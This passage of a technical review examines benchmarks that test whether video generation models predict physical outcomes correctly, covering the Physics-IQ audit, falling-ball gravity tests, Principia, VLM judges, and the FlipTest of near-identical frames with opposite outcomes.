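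Eight systems are too few to establish that. The figures are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.4. Without Sora, the correlation changes sign, to about +0.2. Sora also lost points because it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which has little to do with physics. The results do show that a model can make convincing video and still predict these experiments badly.

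The best scores have since doubled. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 59.7 for NVIDIA's largest Cosmos 3 model when it receives video and 43.8 when it receives one frame. Generating several clips and keeping the one that a second model rates as most plausible raises these scores to 63.4 and 48.9.

### The 2026 audit

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself, with two of the original researchers as advisers. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test clips. Some prompts contradicted the film, and others left out something the outcome depended on, such as the speed of a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe toward a rubber duck. In 59 clips, something other than the experiment moved, such as the mechanical grabber that had released a falling object, so a model could lose points for failing to predict that movement.

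Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts to suit each model and froze the parts of the films where equipment moved. They also scored each clip separately by averaging four ratios that cannot exceed 1, so pixel error now counts for a quarter of the score. They then tested six models that generate video from one frame.

| Model | Original score | Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
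| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 stayed in the same order (a Kendall's τ of 0.46). Wan2.2 fell from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. The new formula alone did not change the order. Freezing the equipment lowered every model's score, and Wan2.2's the most, so part of its lead probably came from movement that was not part of the experiment. Better prompts raised every model's score except Wan2.2's. They doubled Sora 2's score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement.

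At least one of the new prompts may help the model too much. The tennis ball prompt now states that the ball "hits the rubber duck", which is part of what the model is supposed to predict. Naming the tray in a prompt had a similar effect on the bouncing balls in *Motion Without State*.

The audit also found that Sora 2's score on the same films and prompts fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 13.5 in December. Its pixel error rose from 0.5 to 4.2 percent of the maximum, as it would if the camera had started to move. OpenAI may have changed the model or the way it handles requests. A score for a commercial model may describe only the version available at the time of the test. Developers have begun to use the repaired benchmark, for instance in *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026).

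### Asking people instead

Human raters don't need film of the real outcome, because they can accept any ending that looks possible. *VideoPhy* (2024) had people rate whether generated clips matched their prompts and followed physical common sense. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 197 actions, mostly sports, with 3,940 prompts written by a language model, and tested video generators on 590 of them.

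Three people rated each clip from 1 to 5 for its match to the prompt and, in a separate task, for its physics. The physics raters did not see the prompt, so a clip of the wrong event could still get full marks for physics. A clip passed if both average ratings rounded to at least 4. The best model, Wan2.1, had a pass rate of 32.6 percent, and 21.9 percent on a harder set of 60 actions. Sora's pass rate was 23.3 percent, but it was tested on only 60 clips.

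These ratings date from early 2025. *SPAR* (2026) tests newer models on the harder prompts but appears to use an automatic evaluator, so its results are not directly comparable. Bansal and colleagues trained such an evaluator, and its physics ratings correlated with people's at only 0.37.

VideoPhy-2 gives better evidence than Physics-IQ that a video's appearance and its physical accuracy are separate, because it compares individual clips instead of eight systems. People's physics ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with an automatic score for visual appeal. Visual appeal isn't the same as realism, but the result suggests that developers can't expect better physics just from making clips more attractive.

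Raters found violations of the conservation of mass or momentum in about 40 percent of the cases where those laws applied, such as a change in the number of oranges a juggler had. They found reflection errors in less than 20 percent of the relevant cases, which seems surprisingly low given how badly image models fill in mirrors. The raters may have missed many errors, because people are poor at noticing wrong reflections.

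Bansal and colleagues objected that no one knew whether Physics-IQ scores agreed with human judgement. In the version they published in 2026, Motamed and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements on 25 scenes. People judged a generated clip more plausible than the real one in only 3 of 200 comparisons. When they chose between two generators, they preferred the higher-scoring one in three of four pairings. The exception was a pair with nearly equal scores.

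### One concept at a time

When several things happen in a scene, a low score doesn't show which of them the model got wrong. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate single concepts, using 425 simulated clips and 44 real ones to test motion, object permanence, support, and how size changes with distance. A model continues each clip, and a program compares every object's outline with the correct one.

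On the simulated clips, NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos models had average overlaps of 0.26 to 0.45. This measure is strict, since a ball drawn half its own width from the right place has an overlap of only 0.24. Small errors also grow over the course of a clip. One Cosmos model averaged 0.45 when it generated 33 frames and 0.26 when it generated 121.

However, the scenes do not fully isolate the concepts they test. In the object permanence category, the models' overlaps were 0.48 to 0.74 on a scene where a ball passes behind columns, but only 0.14 to 0.21 on a scene where two balls bounce. These results should be closer if the scenes measured only whether a model keeps track of hidden objects. The difference probably comes from how hard the motion is to predict.

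In another part of WorldBench, Upadhyay and colleagues measured physical constants from the generated motion, which does not require matching a particular ending. For example, they filmed a steel ball sinking through a liquid and had models continue the clip. If the ball has radius r and sinks at a steady speed v, the liquid's viscosity is

η = 2r²(ρₛ − ρ_f)g / 9v

where ρₛ and ρ_f are the densities of the ball and the liquid and g is the strength of gravity. In the real films, honey came out about 11 times as viscous as glycerine, so the ball should sink roughly 11 times more slowly in honey. Most models barely distinguished the liquids. They did better with a block sliding down a ramp, and most correctly gave rubber more friction than plastic.

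In simulations of falling objects, gravity averaged 10.5 metres per second squared for Cosmos 2.5, 5.8 for Kling 3.0 and 1.2 for Runway Gen-4.5, compared with the correct value of 9.8. Cosmos had an advantage because it received video, while the other two received a single frame. Its values still varied by about 4 from clip to clip, whereas measurements from real films varied by 0.4. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models usually draw a realistic path but move the object along it at the wrong rate.

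### When a possible future scores badly

A generator can also lose points on Physics-IQ for a clip that breaks no law of physics. Suppose a ball lands exactly on a peg and is equally likely to end up one unit to the left or one unit to the right. A generator that gets these odds right will still put the ball on the wrong side half the time. The ball is then two units from where it should be, a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2. A generator that always leaves the ball in the middle, where no real ball would stay, has a lower average of 1.

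Li and Wang (*What One Sample Cannot See*, 2026) found that this affects real scores. They cut the generator CogVideoX's denoising steps from 50 to 2, which made moving objects blurry and often stopped them too early. But its Physics-IQ score on the centre-view films rose from 30.1 to 35.6.

The motion masks contribute to this by rewarding stillness. If nothing moves in either the real or the generated frame, the overlap counts as perfect. Let p be the probability that something moves in the real frame, and J the average overlap a generator achieves when it does. A still picture then scores 1 − p on average and a moving one scores pJ, so the still picture scores higher unless p is greater than 1/(1 + J). With an overlap of 0.3, showing movement improves the expected score only if p is above about 77 percent.

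Li and Wang's remedy is to generate two clips, x₁ and x₂, from the same starting frame. If y is the real film and d the distance between two clips, the corrected error is

½[d(x₁, y) + d(x₂, y)] − ½d(x₁, x₂)

The last term lowers the error when a generator's outputs vary. In the peg example, using plain instead of squared distance, the generator with the right odds has an average error of 0.5, while the one that leaves the ball in the middle has an average error of 1. On the score that Li and Wang built from this formula, all five models they tested did worse with two steps than with their usual number of steps.

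The generators still did poorly after the correction. With the usual number of steps, they scored 0.70 to 0.77, where 1 would mean they matched the real range of outcomes. Tiny patches of random movement would score about 0.7. So the low scores on Physics-IQ are not just the result of generators producing a different possible future.

Some of the shortfall still comes from missing information. The two takes of a scene have nearly the same push or starting speed, but a single frame does not show either. Even a generator with perfect physics would therefore produce a wider range of endings than the two takes do, and would usually score below 100. When Li and Wang gave a Cosmos model the preceding second of film, its corrected score rose by 0.10, and much of that gain disappeared when they shuffled the frames. The standard for a score of 100 is also too strict because the two takes are copies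 of one file in 14 of the 66 centre-view scenes, so the benchmark underestimates how much real events vary.

A low overall score is therefore more like the loose test in the first section's table than the controlled one, because a coherent generator could often score low too. Failures in particular scenes can be much stronger evidence. If the rubber duck stops the chain of dominoes, those beyond it should stay standing however fast the first ones fell. A clip in which they topple untouched is wrong at any speed. The audit scores each clip separately, which makes such cases easier to find.

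## Falling objects: checking a physical law within the generated clip

A ball that seems to fall too slowly in a generated clip may still be consistent with normal gravity, whereas dominoes that topple untouched are wrong at any speed. On Earth, a ball dropped from 1 metre lands after 0.45 seconds. If it takes 0.90 seconds in the clip, gravity there may be a quarter of its normal strength. But the clip could also show a normal fall at half speed, or the ball could be four times as large and four times as far away as it seems, and be falling 4 metres. The larger scene would look the same because an object's size in the image depends on its real size divided by its distance from the camera.

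Measuring acceleration in metres per second squared from a generated clip requires assuming a scale and a playback speed. The weak gravity that Upadhyay and colleagues measured in some generators' clips could therefore be partly due to slow motion.

### Two balls in one clip

A second ball gets round the problem. A ball dropped from height h lands after a time t = √(2h/g), where g is the strength of gravity. With two balls, dividing one squared time by the other cancels g:

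t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

Balls dropped from 2 metres and 1 metre land after 0.64 and 0.45 seconds. The squares of these times, 0.41 and 0.20, have a ratio of 2, the same as the heights. Playing the clip at half speed doubles both times, to 1.28 and 0.90 seconds, but the ratio of their squares is still 2, so the check doesn't depend on playback speed. If both balls are the same distance from the camera, it doesn't depend on scale either, and the heights can be measured in pixels.

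A simpler form of the relation is that when the lower ball lands, the higher one should have fallen the same distance. This holds even if the playback speed changes partway through or air slows the balls, because identical balls released together move identically until one lands.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, applied this test to six generators. They rendered starting frames with sports balls in mid-air, had the models continue them, and followed the balls with tracking software. In 75 scenes, a single ball fell from between 0.5 and 4 metres, and the researchers calculated gravity as if the clips ran at normal speed. In 50 more scenes, two identical balls fell from different heights, and the researchers counted how many extra frames the higher ball needed to fall as far as the lower one had fallen when it landed.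 The correct answer is zero, and a negative number means the higher ball fell faster.

| Model | Median gravity (m/s²) | Median after one speed correction per model | Average lag of the higher ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.3 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Wan 5B | 1.2 | 7.2 | −4.2 |
| Wan 14B | 1.2 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Hunyuan | 1.2 | 7.1 | – |
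| Wan 5B after extra training | 6.4 | 9.7 | −1.0 |
| Wan 14B after extra training | 5.6 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

Stating the heights and distances in metres in the prompt didn't help. Speeding up each model's clips by a fixed factor (2.1 to 2.8, depending on the model) brought the typical gravitational acceleration much closer to the correct 9.8 m/s², but individual clips still varied widely. The middle half of Veo 3's values ran from 4.2 to 13.7 m/s².

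That rules out the possibility that each model slows all its clips by the same factor, but film-makers slow different scenes by different amounts, and a generator could imitate that. Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore tried a separate correction for each scene, calculated from two random seeds and tested on two others. Veo 3's median gravity was then 9.77 m/s², with the middle half of values between 8.6 and 11.1. But each scene's correction is calculated from the true value of gravity, so it would make any repeatable fall look right. Veo 3's single-ball falls were fairly repeatable, and those clips can't show whether the falls were wrong or just slow.

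The two-ball clips could reveal errors that playback speed doesn't explain, and Veo 3 had the largest average lag. Suppose the lower ball takes 24 frames to land and the higher one takes 31 to fall the same distance. The higher ball's acceleration is then only about 60 percent of the lower one's, and changing the playback speed can't make them equal.

The lag could also arise if one ball hung in the air for a few frames and then fell correctly, since the prompt asked for two balls to drop but didn't say at the same moment. Hanging in the air would still be an error, because the starting frame shows both balls unsupported, but the error would be in when the ball started to fall rather than in how it fell.

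Thozhiyoor and colleagues also conclude that larger models did worse. The two-ball results support this for Cosmos but not for Wan, where the larger model's average lag was closer to zero and its lags varied much less.

### A repair with 100 clips

The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each Wan model on 100 rendered clips of a single falling ball (last two rows of the table). Wan 5B's average gravity rose from 1.8 to 6.4, about two thirds of the Earth's. The two balls also fell more nearly together, although no training clip contained two. On 361 real scenes of falling objects, the error in the objects' positions fell by 14 percent. Cubes sliding down ramps looked better too, but the researchers tried only 12 such scenes and reported no measurements.

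Some of the improvement in the two-ball test comes from faster falls. With gravity 3.6 times as strong, a fall takes about half as many frames, which by itself would cut Wan 5B's lag from about 4 frames to 2. The adapter cut it to 1 and narrowed the range of lags from 65 frames to 12, so it did more than speed up the clips.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that the models already contain relevant knowledge but weight it wrongly. A hundred clips do seem too few to teach an untrained network about falling. Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on at least 30,000 clips of much simpler scenes. But the existing knowledge could be less than a law of gravity. Wan could already draw a ball moving downward, and the adapter may have taught it how quickly the ball should speed up. With 80 million adjustable numbers, the adapter was more than three times the size of Kang and colleagues'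 smallest complete model.

A useful control would be to train another adapter on 100 clips that follow a false law, such as balls falling at constant speed. If Wan learned that law just as quickly and applied it to two balls, the quick repair would show that Wan is easy to retrain, but would be weak evidence about whether it had represented gravity beforehand.

### Principia: eight relations between pairs of objects

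Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the idea to eight kinds of motion. They filmed 401 scenes containing pairs of objects and edited some of the starting frames to make 529 in all. A generator receives the starting frame and a prompt, and a program measures the two objects' motion in the clip it produces. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

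S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

For example, two blocks of the same material should slide down matching ramps in the same time, even if one is heavier. If one arrives after 20 frames and the other after 30, the clip scores 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Two of the tests use a simpler score, the share of clips in which the correct object travels farther. In every test, a clip scores zero if the objects don't move in roughly the expected direction.

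| What should happen | Real films | Best generator |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of different mass slide down in the same time | 0.96 | 0.85 (Omni) |
| A hollow cylinder rolls down slightly more slowly than a solid one | 0.94 | 0.78 (Omni) |
| A longer pendulum swings more slowly, by the right ratio | 0.90 | 0.55 (Omni) |
| Squared fall times match the ratio of the heights | 0.93 | 0.54 (Wan2.2 14B) |
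| Two identical balls rebound to the same fraction of their heights | 0.98 | 0.50 (Wan2.2 14B) |
| Stretch of a spring is proportional to the mass on it | 0.88 | 0.38 (Veo 3.1) |
| A ball that rolls off a ramp from higher up lands farther away | 1.00 | 0.25 (Veo 3.1) |
| A faster ball, or a lighter block, means the block moves farther | 1.00 | 0.07 (Cosmos 2.5 2B) |

Across the eight tests, Wan2.2 14B averaged 0.42, Google's Omni 0.41 and Veo 3.1 0.38. The other three generators scored between 0.15 and 0.21. All six score around 0.8 on VBench, a standard benchmark of visual quality. The larger Wan model beat the smaller one on seven of the eight relations, including gravity. This is further evidence against the earlier conclusion that larger models do worse.

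The generators did best on the two relations they could satisfy by giving both objects the same motion. The sliding blocks should move identically. A hollow cylinder takes at most about 15 percent longer to roll down a slope than a solid one, so a clip where they tie would score at least 0.93, about as high as the real films. Some of the sample clips do show objects moving alike when they shouldn't. In the Veo 3.1 clips, pendulums of different lengths swing at similar rates, and blocks of different mass stretch their springs by similar amounts.

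The lowest scores probably have another cause, which is that the experiment never properly took place in many clips. Guessing which block moves farther would be right about half the time, so a score of 0.07 suggests that most of those clips failed in a more basic way. In some of the Cosmos clips, the balls jumped onto the blocks instead of pushing them. If every clip had worked as an experiment, an average of 0.42 would mean that quantities that should be equal typically differed by a factor of nearly four. More likely, the average combines moderate errors with many zeros from failed clips.

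### Forty experiments, from falling balls to melting ice

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed 40 experiments that went beyond mechanics to include light, liquids, melting and magnets. They had eight generators make four clips of each experiment, 1,280 in total. Many of the tests again avoid units. A ball launched at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. Even a single dropped ball is enough for such a test, because it should fall distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 over three equal intervals of time, whatever the strength of gravity.

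Some clips can't be used as experiments, for example because the ball vanishes or the ice never melts. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, therefore gives each clip a consistency score C from 0 to 100. Separate software measures the motion and calculates a physics score P on the same scale. The overall score is 0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80, and 0.15C otherwise.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the top score, 57.8 out of 100. MiniMax-H3 came second with 54.9, and CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.8. The next table gives average physics scores across all eight models and the size of error on each task's main measure that would halve the score.

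| Experiment | Average physics score | Error that halves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid settles at the same level in joined tubes | 95.9 | Levels differ by the full height of the frame |
| Large and small sandpiles have the same slope | 83.2 | One slope is twice as steep |
| Pendulum period does not depend on mass | 46.5 | 10% |
| Light reflects at the angle at which it arrives | 41.4 | 90 degrees |
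| Falling ball accelerates steadily | 13.9 | 10% |
| Colliding balls conserve momentum | 5.4 | 10% |

These scores don't show that the generators handle liquids better than gravity, because the test for falls is stricter. The liquid levels in the tubes could differ by a tenth of the frame's height and still earn 91 percent on that measure, while a 10 percent error in a fall loses half the marks. Comparisons between models on the same experiment are safer. In the reflection experiment, Seedance and a version of Wan2.2 trained for visual reasoning had overall scores of about 96, and no other model exceeded 50.

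The freezing experiment shows how much the overall score can depend on the screening. Water should expand by 9 percent as it freezes, but the tolerance is so wide that a clip in which nothing changed would get a physics score of 95.9. Wan2.2's clips scored 95.8, but the VLM rejected all of them, so their overall score was zero. Zero was probably the right score, but it came from the VLM's screening rather than the measurement.

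A physics score of zero can also be ambiguous, because a clip usually gets zero when the software can't resolve the quantity it needs, just as it does for a clear violation. All eight models scored zero for physics on clips of floating ice with a stone frozen inside. The water level should fall when the ice melts and the stone sinks. We can't tell from these scores how often the water rose, the ice failed to melt, or the change was too small to measure.

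Tracking errors matter most where the test is strict. If the software starts timing a fall half an interval before the ball is released, a real fall appears to cover distances in the ratio 1 : 8 : 16 and scores about 5 percent on that measure. Gao and colleagues tested their software on 480 animations with correct physics, which averaged 97.5, but clean animations are easier to track than generated balls that blur or change shape. Principia's real films are a more realistic check, but the researchers had kept only those that passed a manual inspection, which covered the tracking too.

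### Can a vision-language model judge the physics instead?

Measuring every clip takes a lot of work, and many benchmarks instead use a VLM to judge whether the physics is right. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four VLMs on real films and simulated videos, some of which were made to break one of Principia's relations. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 66 or 67 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures), where guessing would give about 50. It scored 90 percent on springs but did no better than chance on rolling cylinders. The other three averaged between 50 and 55 percent. The prompts named the motion to check but not the relation, so the VLMs could have failed either because they didn't apply the right law or because they misjudged the timing.

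VLMs are better at detecting objects than at judging how they move. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88 percent of questions about objects but only 65 percent of those about physics. A VLM is therefore better suited to their screening, where it mainly checks that the ball is still there, than to judging whether the ball fell correctly. When they had Qwen3.6-27B score the physics directly, it ranked pairs of clips the same way as a human rater 43 percent of the time, while the measurements did so 52 percent of the time.

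Different VLMs also make different mistakes. In *Apple-π* (2026), two VLM judges ranked generators similarly, but one was sometimes more lenient toward natural-looking motion that broke a physical law. Specialised training can reduce bias. A judge trained for *PhyGround* (2026) had a relative bias of 3.3 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge with low overall bias is useful for ranking generators, but it can still overrate some clips and underrate others.

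Human ratings are not a reliable standard for this either. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, raters agreed with each other on only 57 percent of pairs. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had people rate 119 robot clips generated from prompts that stated a hidden property, such as tea as thick as molasses. Of the 47 clips that looked physically plausible, 34 failed to show the property, and the tea often poured like water. The generator with the highest plausibility ratings showed the robot completing its task in only 7 percent of these clips. Its robot often barely moved, so there was little motion that could break physical laws.

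### How much does one broken relation rule out?

If two balls in the same clip fall with different accelerations, the generator can't have calculated both paths correctly from one value of gravity. Slow motion or misjudged size could explain a slow fall but not this difference, so the difference is much stronger evidence against a coherent world model.

It is still compatible with an imprecise representation of gravity. As with the balls and humps, imprecision should cause errors in both directions, so the higher ball would be early about as often as late. Wan 14B's results look somewhat like this, with a median lag of 1 frame and a range from 14 frames early to 16 late. Veo 3's median lag was 7 frames, which suggests a consistent bias and is harder to explain as imprecision.

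A generator in which everything fell as slowly as on the Moon would get a perfect score on the two-ball test, because the test deliberately ignores the strength of gravity. That is reasonable for checking whether the generator applies one rule to both balls, but a robot that learned to catch from those clips would close its hand too late on Earth.

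## The Flip Test: nearly identical first frames with opposite outcomes

Before a robot can time a catch, it has to know whether the object will fall. A box that sticks out over the edge of a table tips when its centre of mass passes the edge, which for a uniform cube 20 centimetres wide means an overhang of more than 10 centimetres. The cube should stay at 9.2 centimetres and fall at 10.8, although pictures of the two look almost the same.

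A clip of the box falling would look convincing whichever picture it started from, so a single clip can't show whether the overhang affected the generator's output. FlipTest, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley, therefore compares clips generated from both pictures.

### Pairs, controls and sweeps

The benchmark starts with 300 pairs of first frames. The two frames in each pair differ in one small detail that changes the outcome. Half of the pairs come from ten tasks built in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one task, a ball rests on the mouth of a pipe and is either slightly too wide to drop through or just narrow enough. The other 150 pairs are photographs or realistic pictures of 15 everyday tasks, such as throwing a ring at a post or pouring water into a cup.

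The two frames in each simulated pair have the same camera position and colours, and lie at equal distances δ on either side of the tipping point. For the box, δ ranges from 0.8 to 4.5 centimetres. The researchers simulated every scene to confirm its outcome.

A video model receives one frame and a prompt that names the possible outcomes, and generates one clip. Two VLMs, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then label the clip with the outcome it shows, even if the motion is unrealistic. A clip is correct only if both labels match the true outcome. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both clips are correct.

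A model that changed its output after any change to the picture would get some pairs right by accident. To detect this, Luo and colleagues made 150 control groups of four simulated frames, at −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the tipping point. Each step from one frame to the next is the same size, but only the middle step crosses the tipping point. A coherent model has to change the outcome there and keep it the same on the outer steps. The measure is

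selective sensitivity = crossing flip rate − same-side flip rate

The crossing flip rate is how often the outcome changes on the middle step, and the same-side flip rate is how often it changes on the outer steps. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always shows the same outcome scores 0, and one that picks outcomes at random scores 0 on average.

For each of four simulated tasks, the researchers also made four sweeps of 30 frames that run from one side of the tipping point to the other, with most frames close to it. If a model reads the scene perfectly, the box never falls before that point and always falls after it. If it reads the scene imprecisely, the fall rate rises gradually in an S-shaped curve. A flat line means the position doesn't affect how often the box falls.

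### What a score below chance means

Random guessing gets both frames of a pair right ½ × ½ = 25 percent of the time. A model that always makes the box fall scores 0, because it is wrong about one frame in every pair. More generally, suppose the box falls with probability p from either frame. The model solves the pair if the box falls in the clip where it should and stays in the other, so its expected pair accuracy is

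p(1 − p)

This is 25 percent when p is 0.5 and 9 percent when p is 0.9. A model that ignores the difference between the frames can therefore expect at most 25 percent, and its expected score falls the more it favours one outcome. A score below 25 percent mostly means that the model showed the same outcome twice, not that it has the physics backwards.

A model with the physics backwards would swap the outcomes, making the box stay when it should fall and fall when it should stay. A model that ignores the difference between the frames would swap them with probability p(1 − p), as often as it solves a pair. If a model solves many more pairs than it swaps, the difference must be affecting its output, even if its pair accuracy is low.

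### Results for 11 video models

The table gives pair accuracy for seven of the 11 models, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Real pairs | Simulated pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 18.3% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 25.3% | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| Wan2.2 | 24.7% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| Wan2.2 trained for visual reasoning | 22.7% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 22.0% | 5.3% | 13.7% |
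| Cosmos3-Nano | 16.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 9.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% |

No model solved more than 8 of the 150 simulated pairs. Cosmos3-Super did better than the smaller Cosmos3-Nano only on real pairs, and training for visual reasoning did not change Wan2.2's average. Google had released a successor to the top model earlier the same month. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, describes the successor as more consistent.

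Adding up the results of all 11 models shows how they failed.

| Result | Real pairs | Simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in both clips | 912 | 857 |
| Solved | 307 | 60 |
| Swapped | 55 | 42 |
| Unclear clip, or judges disagreed | 376 | 691 |
| Total | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The comparison with guessing is a little unfair to the models, because a guess always gives a readable answer and many of the clips didn't. In some, objects duplicated, changed shape or flew into the air. But even excluding the pairs in the fourth row, the models solved only 6 percent of simulated pairs.

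When the models showed opposite outcomes for a real pair, they matched them to the correct frames more than five times as often as they swapped them. Luo and colleagues write that the frame contains the information that decides the outcome and that video models "just miss it", which is too strong for these scenes.

Much of this success may come from familiar visual cues. In one real task, the two frames differ in whether a brush has paint on it, and a model can predict the outcomes from how painting usually looks. The models did best on a task in which a hand lowers one cup onto another and only a smaller cup fits inside, solving 53 percent of the pairs on average. For real objects at the edge of a desk, where position decides the outcome, they solved 4.5 percent, about as few as in the simulated scenes.

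On simulated pairs, solved pairs outnumbered swapped pairs by a margin small enough to be chance. The controls, which use only simulated scenes, gave a similar result. Selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and the 95 percent confidence interval for every model included zero.

Luo and colleagues ran the sweeps with three of the video models and the image generator Nano Banana Pro. Events such as a fall were at most 6 percentage points more common past the tipping point than before it. In each task the models usually produced the same outcome, even at the ends of the sweep. Imprecision could explain many of the errors in earlier tests, such as a slightly misplaced vanishing point, but it can't explain how little the outcomes changed across the sweep, because an imprecise model should still get the clear cases right.

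### Reading the scene, working out the outcome and drawing it

To show the box correctly, a generator has to read the overhang from the picture, predict whether the box will fall, and draw the result. Luo and colleagues tried to find out which step fails by giving the same frames to systems that skip a step or carry it out separately.

A VLM answers in text, so it doesn't have to draw anything. On the controls, Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer on 61 percent of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15 percent of the others, a selective sensitivity of 0.46. On the sweeps, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced S-shaped curves, but both began to predict the event too early.

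The VLMs still had trouble with close cases. When Gemini 4 Argon answered directly from the picture, it solved 87 percent of real pairs but only 38 percent of the sweep frames nearest the tipping point, no better than guessing. Its errors within a task were mostly in the same direction. For example, it predicted that 42 blocks at rest on a slope would slide.

The researchers then had Gemini 4 Argon write and run code to measure the picture before answering. With this method, it solved 93 percent of real pairs and made only three errors on the 480 sweep frames, so the frames contain enough information to settle nearly every case. It did worst when the outcome depended on a three-dimensional quantity that is hard to measure from one viewpoint. For example, it solved only 60 percent of pairs with a stack of books leaning on a prop.

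Another version of the agent recorded a prediction based on its measurements alone, then rebuilt each scene in MuJoCo and simulated it. The simulation changed that prediction in only 4 of 761 cases, so working out the outcome was easy once the agent had measured the scene. This is partly due to the researchers' choice of tasks, most of which come down to comparing two lengths, positions or angles.

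To test whether models can draw an outcome they are given, Luo and colleagues stated the true outcome in the prompt. The prompt said that the box would fall, rather than that it would either stay or fall. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's pair accuracy rose from 18.3 to 73.7 percent (86.7 percent on real pairs and 60.7 percent on simulated ones). If its errors in the two clips of a pair were independent, it drew the stated outcome in about 86 percent of clips. The other ten models also improved.

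Generating a stated outcome can be much harder in other scenes. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on uncertain events, such as a coin toss or a bowling shot, with prompts that named one possible result. The clips showed the named result only 38 to 58 percent of the time.

Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state of the scene and secondarily at drawing the outcome. Their evidence for the first part is indirect. The VLMs and agents are separate systems, so their success shows that the information is in the picture, but it doesn't show where a video generator goes wrong. When the prompt states the outcome, the generator no longer has to read the scene or work out what happens, so the rise to 73.7 percent doesn't show which of those two steps caused the failures.

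A prompt that gave the overhang in centimetres but not the outcome could show whether the generator fails to read the picture or fails to work out the outcome. If the box then fell only when it should, the problem was evidently in reading the picture. That result would not show whether the generator had encoded the overhang internally without using it.

A prompt that states a false outcome would also help. For example, it could say that a box falls when the first frame shows only 5 centimetres of the box hanging over the edge. If the model then made the box fall, it would be following the prompt rather than the picture.

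### Other explanations for the low scores

Luo and colleagues note in their limitations section that the benchmark covers mostly rigid objects near a threshold, provides only one starting frame, and uses outcomes that depend on a single factor. Scenes with several interacting factors should be harder, so these limits narrow what the test covers but don't excuse the failures. The single frame is also less of a problem here than it was for the lamp in the earthquake, because the prompt specifies that the box is at rest.

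Other features of the test could have lowered the scores more directly. Each model generated only one clip per frame, so a weak effect of the overhang would be easy to miss in any one pair. Suppose the box falls in 60 percent of the clips where it should and 40 percent of the clips where it shouldn't. The model would solve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of pairs and swap the outcomes in 16 percent. But over 150 pairs most of the random variation averages out, so such a model would score far above 5 percent.

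Pu and colleagues generated 50 clips from each starting picture and found that a pencil's initial lean had a weak effect on which way it fell. When the pencil began upright, Wan2.2 made it fall left in 16 clips and right in 33. When it began leaning left, it should always have fallen left, but it did so in only 27 clips and fell right in 19. The researchers also made changes that should not matter, such as adding a sign that suggested where a ball would land, and these shifted the outcomes of several models.

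They then trained LoRA adapters for Wan2.2 on different mixtures of left and right falls. After training with 80 percent left falls, the leaning pencil fell left in all 50 clips, but the upright one also fell left in 48. After training with only right falls, the leaning pencil fell right in 35 of the 36 clips with a readable outcome. The training changed how often pencils fell left overall but never produced a model that got both pencils right.

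A strong bias towards one outcome would explain why the models so often showed the same outcome twice in the Flip Test. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) found such biases even in events that should be random. They generated 32 clips of each scene with six models, using identical inputs and different random seeds. Most models were biased towards a few outcomes, and in Veo 3.1's clips a die always landed on the same number.

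The VLM judges are another source of error. They agreed with each other on 86 percent of clips, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same answer as a human on 79 percent of a sample of 600. But when the prompt included the outcome, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised both correct outcomes in 73.7 percent of Gemini Omni's pairs, so it can usually read a correct clip. That test used one judge and the original used two, but this makes little difference. With Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, Gemini Omni's original score on real pairs would have been 34.7 percent instead of 31.3.

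Only 59 of the 300 frames called "real" come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic pictures, and the researchers know the correct outcome only from how they made the picture. Some of these outcome labels could be wrong, but the measuring agent's answers matched both labels in 93 percent of pairs, so wrong labels can't explain most of the failures.

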